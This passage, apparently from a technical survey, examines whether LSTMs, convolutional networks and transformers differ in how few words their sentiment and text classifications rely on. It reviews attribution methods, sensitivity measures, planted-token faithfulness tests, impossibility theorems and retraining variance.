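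If a network mainly adds up contributions from individual words, per-text concentration depends heavily on the text. "Masterpiece" will dominate a review with no other words of praise or blame, but have a modest share of the importance in a review with twenty. Architectures could still differ in how far neutral words move the state, which would affect concentration because small movements add up over a long review. Suppose "masterpiece" moves the total by 3 in a review of 175 words. If each of the other 174 words moves it by 0.01 in either direction, "masterpiece" has 63 per cent of the importance. If each moves it by 0.05, the share is 26 per cent.

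## Comparisons with convolutional networks and transformers

Recurrent networks add up evidence in much the same way with or without gates, so concentration might differ more between recurrent networks and networks that do not read word by word. Several studies have compared LSTMs with convolutional networks and transformers, but most measure a property related to concentration, such as how easily a small change to the input flips the label, rather than concentration itself.

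### Sufficient sets in an LSTM and a convolutional network

Carter and colleagues came closest to counting the words each network relies on. They trained an LSTM and a convolutional network on 70,000 beer reviews to predict aroma ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The LSTM had two layers, both processing the text forwards. The convolutional network had 128 filters for windows of three words, followed by max-pooling. On test reviews, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.756 for the LSTM and 0.741 for the convolutional network. They then used backward selection to find sufficient sets in reviews for which a network predicted a rating of at least 0.85 (positive) or at most 0.45 (negative).

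The LSTM's sets were small. The median set for aroma held 3.9 per cent of the review's words, or about five words in a review of 120, and the largest held 17.3 per cent. For LSTMs trained on appearance and palate, the medians were 2.6 and 2.4 per cent. The search method affects these sizes. For aroma, adding words in order of their integrated gradients until the output reached the threshold gave a median of 7.7 per cent, and using LIME's order gave 7.2 per cent.

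The published sizes are for the LSTM only, so the networks have to be compared by the words in their sets. Carter and colleagues pooled the sets from both networks and clustered those that shared many words. The table shows some of the clusters, with the number of times each set occurred.

| Predicted aroma | Most frequent sets in the cluster | Share of the cluster from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "great" (248), "amazing" (119), "wonderful" (112) | 21% |
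| Positive | "delicious" (56) | 0% |
| Positive | "excellent" (42) | 5% |
| Positive | "very nice" (23) | 0% |
| Positive | "complex aroma" (5) | 70% |
| Negative | "not" (247), "no" (105), "bad" (104) | 29% |
| Negative | "faint" (82) | 0% |
| Negative | "vomit" (26) | 62% |
| Negative | "rotten garbage" (1) | 100% |

For positive reviews, the convolutional network seems to need fewer words than the LSTM. In a separate list of the LSTM's positive clusters, every set has at least two words and none occurred more than three times, so the hundreds of one-word sets such as "great" probably came from the convolutional network. The contrast is weaker for negative reviews, where the LSTM also had one-word sets, including "vomit" 16 times and "awful" 15 times.

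The percentages are harder to interpret because they depend on how many sets each network contributed in total. If the LSTM supplied a quarter of all the sets, a share of 21 or 29 per cent would be close to chance. Each of the three clusters that came entirely from the LSTM consists of a single set that occurred once.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is worse than the LSTM at distinguishing praise for aroma from praise for taste or looks, because many of its sets consist of general praise. The accuracy figures give this little support. The LSTM was only slightly better on the test reviews, and the convolutional network had a higher correlation (0.662, compared with the LSTM's 0.598) on a further 994 reviews in which people had marked the relevant sentences.

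Max-pooling may explain some of the one-word sets. Each filter passes on only its largest value, so a strong response to "great" remains when average vectors replace all the other words. An LSTM has to preserve its response through every masked position that follows. The convolutional network may therefore be better than an LSTM at recognising an isolated "great" and still use many other words when it has the whole review.

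The sets from one network were typically not sufficient for the other. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a second network gave the same label to 81.3 per cent of their shortened sentence pairs. The two results are compatible, because keeping a label is a much easier test than reaching an output of 0.85. The first comparison also used only one trained network of each kind, so it is unclear whether two LSTMs would have agreed any better.

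### Attribution methods tested on three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues covered all three families. They trained five copies each of a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on three tasks: e-SNLI, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. They were testing attribution methods, and scored each method on five properties:

- how well its top words match the words that people marked as evidence
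- how well its scores predict the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by how far performance falls as the top words are masked
- whether copies of a network with similar internal activity get similar scores
- whether texts that cause similar activity get similar scores

The table gives the best method for each architecture and task, with its average score over the five properties on a scale from 0 to 1. All the gradient methods in the table use the norm. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

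| Architecture | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME, 0.809 | Gradient, 0.687 | Gradient times input, 0.754 |
| Convolutional network | Gradient times input, 0.881 | Gradient, 0.796 | LIME, 0.681 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input, 0.820 | Gradient times input, 0.685 | Guided backpropagation, 0.720 |

Some methods that run on any classifier, and so could be used to compare architectures, did worse here than random scores. On film reviews, erasure scored 0.323 for BERT, against 0.517 for random scores. LIME scored 0.233 for the LSTM, against 0.343 for random scores. The LSTM also classified film reviews poorly, with an F1 of 0.567, against 0.773 for the convolutional network and 0.856 for BERT.

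None of the five properties measures concentration. Faithfulness comes closest, and the convolutional network scored highest on it under seven of the nine methods. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the network's simple design makes it easier to explain. But masking the top-ranked words lowers performance steeply only if the prediction depends on a few words and the method ranks those words first. Suppose two classifiers each rely on five words in a 50-word text. If a method ranks all five in the top five for one classifier but only three of them for the other, masking the top 10 per cent lowers the first classifier's performance more, although both are equally concentrated.

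Agreement with the words people marked was highest for BERT. It was higher for the convolutional network than for the LSTM, even on e-SNLI, where the LSTM was more accurate. Agreement doesn't measure concentration either, since it depends only on how the words rank. The marked words do show that the amount of evidence varies between tasks. People marked about 56 of 835 tokens (7 per cent) in an average film review, but 10 of 20.5 (49 per cent) in an average tweet. A classifier that used exactly the evidence people use would look concentrated on the reviews and diffuse on the tweets.

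### Sensitivity and sparse functions

Some comparisons of LSTMs and transformers use a concept from theoretical computer science. The sensitivity of a classifier at a given input is the number of positions where a change to that position alone would flip the label. The theory treats an input x as a string of n zeros and ones:

s(f, x) = Σᵢ [1 if f(x) ≠ f(x with position i changed), 0 if not]

The average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all possible inputs. A function is k-sparse if its output depends on at most k fixed positions. Changing any other position has no effect, so a k-sparse function has an average sensitivity of at most k.

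Suppose a text has five positions, and each holds either a word of praise or a word of blame. There are 32 such texts.

| Rule for a positive label | Positions used | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The first word is praise | 1 | 1 |
| The first two words are of the same kind | 2 | 2 |
| Most of the words are praise | 5 | 1.875 |
| All five words are praise | 5 | 0.3125 |
| The number of words of praise is even | 5 | 5 |

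For the majority rule, a text with three words of praise has a sensitivity of 3, because changing any of the three to blame flips the label. The same holds for a text with three words of blame. These two kinds make up 20 of the 32 texts, and the others have a sensitivity of 0, so the average sensitivity is 20 × 3 / 32, or 1.875.

A classifier can therefore have low sensitivity and still use many words. The majority rule uses all five positions but has a lower average sensitivity than the second rule, which uses two. The gap between the number of words used and the sensitivity grows with length. A majority vote over 101 words has an average sensitivity of about 8, the same as a rule that checks whether eight fixed positions contain an even number of words of praise. In a unanimous text, no single change can flip a majority vote, because so many words support the label.

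Friedgut's junta theorem seems to conflict with this. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that the theorem allows a sparse function to approximate any function of low average sensitivity. But the number of positions the approximation may need grows exponentially with the sensitivity, so the theorem gives no useful limit on that number for the majority function on 101 words. It also assumes that all strings are equally likely, which is not true of sentences in a language.

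### The sensitivity of text tasks

Changing a word of real text at random often produces nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore had a language model propose replacements that fit the context. They recorded the variance of a classifier's output over these replacements, with the output on a scale from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The variance is 0 if every replacement gives the same output, and 1 if half of them give −1 and half +1. They also replaced groups of words, and defined block sensitivity as the largest total over all ways of dividing a text into separate groups P₁, P₂ and so on:

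bs(f, x) = max Σᵢ Var(f when only the words in Pᵢ change)

One of their examples is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". All ten replacements for "gorgeous" were words like "brilliant" and "charming", and the output stayed at +1, so the variance was 0. Flipping the label required replacing more words, as in "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", and the sentence's block sensitivity was 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing "funny" could yield "bleak" as easily as "honest", and the variance for that word was 0.58. This sentence had three separate groups of words whose replacement could flip the label, and its block sensitivity was 1.88.

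The first sentence has the lower sensitivity because it contains three adjectives of praise, and each matters less when the others are present. Here, low sensitivity goes with evidence spread over several words.

Hahn and colleagues also prove a limit on sensitivity for classifiers that average over windows of k words:

bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

C is the greatest length of a window's vector, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can respond to the average. The number of words, n, does not appear in the bound. Changing one word affects at most k of the roughly n vectors in the average, so the effect of each word shrinks as the text gets longer. The simplest such classifier (k = 1) has limited sensitivity even though it averages the vectors of all the words. The proof covers convolutional networks with average pooling, but not the max-pooling kind in the beer-review comparison.

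They then estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks, using RoBERTa as the classifier for most of them. Sentiment and other simple classification tasks mostly had values below 3. The highest averages came from tasks meant to require reasoning, such as RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. Across the tasks, they correlated sensitivity with each classifier's improvement over always giving the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors, −0.82 for a bidirectional LSTM and −0.05 for RoBERTa.

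The LSTM did poorly on sensitive tasks, much like the averaging classifier, and RoBERTa did not. This is weak evidence about architecture, because RoBERTa had been pretrained on a huge amount of text and the LSTM had not. The sensitivity estimates also describe the tasks more than the networks. Estimates made with human labels correlated with those made with RoBERTa's labels at 0.85 on SST2 and 0.91 on RTE. The LSTM's own sensitivity on SST2 correlated with RoBERTa's at only 0.36, even on sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly.

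### Transformers and LSTMs on sparse functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the architectures more directly by training LSTMs and transformers from scratch on strings of zeros and ones. In one task, the strings had 40 positions and the label depended on whether the number of ones in four fixed positions was even. With 30,000 training examples, transformers labelled new strings almost perfectly. LSTMs labelled every training string correctly but only about 50 per cent of new ones, which is chance. The transformers still learned the rule when 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

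The result reversed when the label depended on all 40 positions. LSTMs learned that rule easily, while transformers struggled. Untrained networks showed a similar contrast on five-bit strings. Among 10 million LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed whether the number of ones was even, but none of 10 million transformers did.

The pattern held for easier sparse rules. LSTMs were tested on the majority of five fixed positions, in strings of 50 to 200, and on the value of a single position, in strings of 100 to 700. They did well on both up to a certain length, after which their accuracy on new strings fell below 75 per cent. Transformers were close to perfect even with many wrong labels, but they failed to learn the even-number rule on strings of 100 with five relevant positions. LSTMs also learned that rule when the strings had length 20 and four relevant positions.

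A sparse function depends on a few fixed positions, whereas a word such as "masterpiece" can occur anywhere in a review. A classifier that detects any of a hundred words of praise may rely on a single word in each review and yet depend on every position. Results on sparse functions therefore don't establish that transformers are better at picking out the few words that matter in a review. When Bhattamishra and colleagues tried versions of the tasks with strings of varying length, which are a little more like text, the two architectures performed similarly.

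Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers on the Stanford treebank and IMDB. To measure sensitivity, they replaced each word ten times with a random word from the vocabulary, recorded how often the predicted label changed, and averaged over the words of the text. Transformers had ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on strings with random labels but did not on film reviews, which the paper lists among the results that go against its hypothesis. RoBERTa was less sensitive than either of the networks trained from scratch, possibly because of its pretraining.

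Sensitivity captures the overall level of a classifier's response to word replacements, but because it averages over the words, it doesn't show how that response is divided among them. Even a clear difference in sensitivity would therefore not have shown a difference in concentration. For example, two classifiers both have a sensitivity of 0.1 on a ten-word text if, in the first, every replacement of one particular word flips the label and no other replacement does, while in the second, one in ten replacements of each word flips the label.

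### Shuffled words

If a transformer classifier works by spotting a few keywords, word order should not matter much. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They chose examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, split evenly between two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Accuracy was therefore 100 per cent before shuffling, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows averages over the three models and ten random shuffles.

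| Task | Question | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% |
| RTE | Does one text follow from the other? | 75.7% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% |
| SST2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | 84.0% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% |

A good classifier should show the fall on CoLA, since shuffling usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. In the other tasks, most labels did not change. Pham and colleagues also trained RoBERTa models to be more sensitive to word order, which improved performance on most of the tasks but not on SST2. Word order therefore seems to add little for sentiment beyond what the models already use.

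These results show that the classifiers often behave like a bag of words, but not that they rely on only a few words. Shuffling a 20-word sentence would not change the label from a classifier that adds up equal contributions from all 20 words, or from one that looks only for "masterpiece". In the tasks with two sentences, Pham and colleagues found attention heads that match similar words across the pair, which could involve most of the words in both.

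The evidence for keywords is more direct in SST2, where the polarity of a single salient word predicts the sentence's label at least 60 per cent of the time. That is better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common labels, but well below the classifiers' accuracy.

Pham and colleagues also computed LIME scores for RoBERTa before and after shuffling. The mean absolute score per word fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. They take this to mean that a word's contribution hardly depends on the words around it. However, they tested only sentences whose label had stayed the same under five different shuffles, which favours cases where order does not matter. The mean also reflects only the overall size of the scores, so each word's share of the total could still have changed.

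The study included no LSTM or convolutional network. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy on shuffled Yelp reviews, and the transformers lost 16 on shuffled SST2 sentences, but the two figures aren't comparable. The GRU's figure includes reviews it had labelled wrongly, and shuffling can correct some of those labels. The transformers started from 100 per cent accuracy, so shuffling could only lower it. Yelp reviews are also much longer than SST2 sentences, so they contain more evidence that doesn't depend on word order.

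### Large language models as classifiers

Many people now classify text by giving a large language model a written instruction and the text, without training it on labelled examples. The usual alternative is a fine-tuned encoder, a model such as BERT that is trained further on the task. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares how few words each relies on.

The closest match was *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025), which used integrated gradients to compare three language models built for legal text with a generic BERT. The models were tested on recognising sentences that overrule an earlier decision and on choosing the correct statement of a court's holding from several options. Some holdings could be identified by only one model. Most of the difference in behaviour came from the tokenizers, the programs that split text into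 words and pieces of words. Differences between tokenizers would also distort a comparison of how concentrated the scores are on a few words, unless the scores of each word's pieces were added up first.

Other recent work applies attribution to large language models for different purposes. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts by keeping only the most important tokens. Its importance scores come from BERT-type encoders trained for the task, so they may not reflect which tokens the large model relies on. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies attribution to the large models directly, but it tests eight models on seven text-generation prompts and includes no classification task.

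Unlike an encoder, a prompted model also receives an instruction, so any measurement must either include or exclude the instruction's words. Suppose "masterpiece" has 60 per cent of the importance within a review, and the instruction has as much total importance as the review. The share of "masterpiece" over the whole prompt is then only 30 per cent. Scoring only the review's words would make the figure comparable with an encoder's, but it would leave out the instruction's influence on which words of the review the model uses.

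## When a difference in concentration is a difference between architectures

Suppose someone carries out the missing comparison and finds an average effective number of 4 words for a transformer and 9 for an LSTM, on the same film reviews. The obvious conclusion is that transformers rely on fewer words than LSTMs. To get there from the two averages, one has to assume five things:

1. The importance scores are faithful, so they reflect what each network used.
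2. If the attribution method distorts the scores, it distorts them equally for both networks.
3. The scores are in the same units for both networks.
4. The gap is larger than the gap between two trained copies of one architecture.
5. Nothing except the architecture differs between the networks.

Researchers have tested most of these assumptions, usually for other purposes, and have found cases where each one fails.

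### Scores for planted words

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows in advance which words a trained network uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) addressed this by planting words in the training data. They sampled texts from a dataset, inserted an invented token at a random position in each, and set the label according to the token, regardless of the rest of the text. Adding these texts made the training set 20 per cent larger. In a harder version, each planted text contained two invented tokens, and the label depended on which came first. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a BERT model on each combined training set.

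Two checks showed that the networks used the tokens. Every network trained on a mixture labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new planted texts correctly. Networks trained only on the original data labelled 50 per cent correctly, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table gives precision on SST2. Precision is the fraction of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting one token per text for the single-token rule and two for the ordered pair.

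| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Both networks followed the same rules almost without error, but the method that works best for BERT is the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. Applying either method to both networks would therefore show a difference between the architectures that comes mostly from the method. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged. All their figures come from a single run,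 although the general pattern was similar on IMDB and on a set of toxic comments.

A method's settings matter nearly as much as the choice of method. For BERT on IMDB with a single planted token, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.59 with an all-zero baseline and 0.99 with a baseline of mask symbols.

LIME is the only method in the table that did reasonably well on both networks, but precision, like a deletion test, depends only on the ranking of tokens. The true share of a planted token is unknown. For example, if the token adds 3 to the raw score for positive, a word of praise adds 2 and a word of blame subtracts 2, the token decides the label but has only 3/7, or 43 per cent, of the importance.

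Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue, the names of actors. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, in 0.3 per cent of the training set altogether, and then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the name from the negative reviews replaced the original name in positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84 to 54 per cent, so the network relied on the name heavily but not completely.

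Their own attribution method, head-based token attribution, starts from the attention heads that push most strongly towards one label. It scores a token by multiplying how much those heads attend to it by how far the information they take from it favours that label. With those heads disabled, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is good evidence that GPT-2 used the heads. Both this method and LIME separated the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did.

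On the same network, head-based attribution also produced scores with lower entropy than LIME or integrated gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues count this as an advantage because the important words are easier to spot. It is a problem for comparing architectures, though, because changing the method made the same classifier look more concentrated. Head-based attribution can't be applied to an LSTM without attention heads, so the LSTM would need a different method and its scores would not be comparable.

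### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail however carefully one applies them. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

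The theorems are about how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value and the others stay fixed. For any pattern of change within that range and any number φ, the class of models contains one that follows the pattern and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature a score of exactly φ.

Suppose a classifier f has a single numerical input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, so that every complete method gives the input a score of f(1) − f(0). In one model, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, and then stays flat. In another, the output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.8, then climbs steeply, reaching 0.5 at 1 and continuing to rise. The score is 0.5 in both models, but changing the input slightly from 1 has no effect on the first model's output and a large effect on the second's.

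Now suppose somebody wants to tell two patterns of change apart from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first pattern in the least favourable model that follows it, and sensitivity is the same for the second pattern. For every such test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no test based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

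The proof requires features that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered. The class of models must also include functions that follow the chosen pattern near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

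The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, none of them text. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

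If the baseline is a single point, such as a vector of zeros, the theorems do not cover deleting a word, because deletion moves the word's vector too far, often all the way to the baseline. Shapley values can still fail in this case because, as with the interchangeable words of praise earlier, they are the same whether one word is enough or all are needed.

Erasure and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems don't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does reveal whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough. They also show that running the model repeatedly can answer the question directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than a rate L, and we want to find out whether it reaches at least ε, starting from 0, somewhere within a distance δ. After n runs at random points, a simple test has a specificity of 1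 and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ.

If 2ε/Lδ is 0.1, then 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, to about 20,000 for ten pixels in the paper's example.

For the same reason, sufficient and flipping sets are preferable to concentration indices, because running the classifier on shortened texts requires no assumption about how to divide credit among the words.

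*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related proof, which suggests that the problem is more common. It shows that linear attributions of single features cannot capture even some extremely simple functions if the features include one correlated group. Scoring whole groups of features avoids the problem in those cases, so "gripping masterpiece" in a review might get one score as a phrase. But the number of important groups is a different quantity from the number of important words, and it depends on how one forms the groups.

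### Networks that had nothing to learn

An unfaithful method could still be useful for comparing networks if it were equally wrong about every network. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested two transformers, BERT and ModernBERT (released in 2024), on texts that contain no evidence for their labels. For example, they built sequences of 20 tokens from full stops and commas and labelled them at random. They trained each network ten times from different random initial weights. As expected, the networks did no better than chance. Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test texts and recorded the highest-scoring token in each.

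Without bias, each of the 20 positions would rank first equally often, and so would each kind of token. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the average distance over the six methods.

| Tokens in the texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Kind of token, BERT | Kind of token, ModernBERT |
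|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation marks, once each | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT's top scores fell on certain positions more often than ModernBERT's did, while ModernBERT's fell more often on certain tokens, so the distortion differs even between two transformers. A study of vocabulary concentration would make ModernBERT look more dependent than BERT on a few kinds of token, although those tokens contained nothing for either network to learn.

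The choice of method also made a large difference. For BERT on full stops and commas, the distance for position was 0.53 with plain gradients and 0.11 with integrated gradients. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the method that differed most from the others on position was also the furthest from an even distribution. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that a method whose results differ from the rest is more likely to be wrong.

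They go further and conclude that the bias should come from the methods and not from the networks. But the output of a network trained on random labels still varies from text to text, and it may really depend more on the first token than on the tenth. The methods disagree on the same network, which shows that they contribute to the bias, but the network may contribute too.

The effect that the scores described in this experiment was also very small. Removing the top token from the punctuation texts changed the probability of the label by an average of at most 0.01, and shares alone would not show how small that change was.

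In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the networks on a task they could learn, which was to tell triples of causal sentences from triples with no causal statements. Each causal triple joined three sentences that each stated a cause and an effect, and was presented in all six orders. F1 was above 0.98. Without a position bias, the top-scoring word would have been in each sentence position a third of the time, but for BERT it was in the last sentence slightly more often, especially when the triple contained no causal statement. This bias was smaller than in the random texts.

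### Fading gradients and first tokens

A word's position matters particularly when one of the networks is recurrent, because the gradient for an early word shrinks as it passes back through every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that in an LSTM this shrinkage depends mainly on the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory survives each step. After 50 steps, about half a per cent of the gradient remains if the gate value is 0.9, and about 60 per cent if it is 0.99.

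This fading can make a network seem to rely on far fewer words than it does. Suppose a network uses all the words of a 100-word review equally, but their scores shrink by 10 per cent for each step back from the end. The effective number of words, calculated from entropy, is then about 26 instead of 100. A transformer that used the words in the same way, but whose scores did not fade, would seem to rely on nearly four times as many.

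Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial series of 100 steps, in which a block of raised or lowered values determined the label and the rest was noise. With the block in the middle, the LSTM labelled 98.6 per cent of the series correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the overlap between its gradients and the true block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block at the end, accuracy was 100 per cent and the overlap was 0.019.

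That measure of overlap compares sizes as well as positions, so gradients that are tiny everywhere score near zero even if they have the right proportions. The heatmaps are better evidence. One heatmap, from a network trained on brain scans, shows noticeable LSTM gradients only in the last few steps.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text. The LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews could carry evidence across a whole review with little loss, so a trained network can avoid most of the fading. And a network that has lost information from the beginning of a review does rely on fewer words, so low scores for early words are correct in that case. Planting a word in the review can show whether the low scores come from the network or from the method. If the word determines the prediction as reliably near the beginning as near the end, but gets a lower score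 near the beginning, the method is at fault.

Transformers have a different weakness, at the start of the text. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to five 8-billion-parameter language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a false claim by a supposed expert. The first token of the prompt was part of the framing and had no bearing on the answer.

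| Model | First token ranked highest | First token among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.4% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.1% | 7.4% |

When the first token did rank highest, its score was typically 1.4 to 1.9 times the next one, and in one case 28 times. A top-1 share would then be high because of a word unrelated to the answer. The two versions of Llama-3-8B have the same architecture and differ only in their later training, yet the problem occurs in a fifth of one version's responses and almost none of the other's. A simple precaution is to leave out the first token for every model in the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the opening words to check that their results didn't depend on them.

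### Matching units

Word pieces, text length and confidence can each create a difference in measured concentration on their own. The remedies are to add up the scores of each word's pieces, compare the effective number of words on identical texts, and compute the scores from the raw difference between two labels' outputs.

Whether integrated gradients works can also depend on whether it is applied to the model's raw score or to its probability. For BERT on the toxic comments, with a mask baseline and a single planted token, Bastings and colleagues measured a precision of 0.69 with the raw score and about 0.27 with the probability. The choice made no large difference to the other gradient methods.

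Summing scores over a word's pieces isn't always neutral, either. Head-based attribution tends to favour the last piece of a word. In the rating "4/10", it scores "10" higher than "4", because the rating's meaning is only complete at "10". The maximum and the sum over the pieces will then differ by an amount that depends on the tokenizer.

### How much retrained copies differ

A trained network depends on its random initial weights and on the order of its training texts. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the initial weights on importance scores in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. For each combination of four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of each) and four datasets, they trained two copies that differed only in the initial weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network. They compared the top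 25 per cent of tokens by importance in texts to which both copies gave the same label.

The overlap is the number of tokens in both top groups, divided by the number in at least one. In a sentence of 20 tokens, each top group has five. If the groups share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Groups chosen at random would overlap by about 14 per cent.

| Method | Overlap between two trained copies | Overlap with an untrained final part |
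|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The overlap between copies varied widely around the averages. For integrated gradients, it ranged from 35 per cent for RoBERTa on financial headlines to 82 per cent for the smaller BERT on IMDB.

The last column compares a trained network with a version whose final layers Zafar and colleagues replaced with random ones. For gradients, the overlap is as high as between two trained copies, so the ranking of the tokens seems to depend little on what the final layers have learned. For SHAP, the overlap is lower, as one would hope. The randomised version kept the trained encoder, so the test is milder than the word "untrained" suggests.

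Fully independent copies would probably differ more than these two, which started from the same pretrained weights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that repeated evidence explains part of the difference. If a review contains five words of praise, one copy may respond most to "gripping" and the other to "masterpiece".

To compare the concentration of two architectures, the index has to be computed for each trained copy. The overlap of top words is not enough, because two copies can rely on different words and be equally concentrated, or rank the words the same way and differ in concentration. Suppose five LSTMs have effective numbers of 8, 11, 9, 14 and 10, and five transformers have 12, 9, 15, 11 and 13. A study that trained only the first of each would report 8 against 12, and one that trained only the fourth would report 14 against 11. The averages are 10.4 for the LSTMs and 12.0 for the transformers,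 and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (transformers minus LSTMs) runs from about −1.7 to 4.9.

Testing one trained network on a thousand reviews gives a precise average for that network, but the claim is about an architecture. Adding more reviews still leaves only one network as a sample of that architecture.

### The range of good models

Retraining shows where ordinary training tends to end up. It doesn't show what an architecture permits. Statisticians have a concept for the second question. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class F whose expected loss is at most ε worse than that of a reference model:

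R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) explains that a model's reliance on a variable is the change in its loss when random draws replace the variable's values. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the good models that make up the Rashomon set. If the range for a variable starts at zero, some of these models don't rely on that variable.

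The same idea can apply to concentration, with a concentration index replacing the reliance on one variable. Suppose the effective number ranges from 3 to 40 among LSTMs within one point of the best accuracy, and from 4 to 45 among transformers that meet the same condition. Then neither architecture forces a network to rely on few words. A difference between the averages of retrained copies would still be real, but it would reflect the combination of the architecture and the way people usually train it.

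Nobody can search all the networks in a Rashomon set. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) cites an exact calculation of the range for random forests, which are far simpler. For neural networks, one could train some copies with a penalty on concentrated scores and others with a reward for them, then keep those whose loss is within ε of the best. The true range would be at least as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest concentrations found. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* also found that existing importance measures were unstable when computed over such sets, so it would be sensible to repeat the procedure on resampled training data.

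### Other differences between the networks

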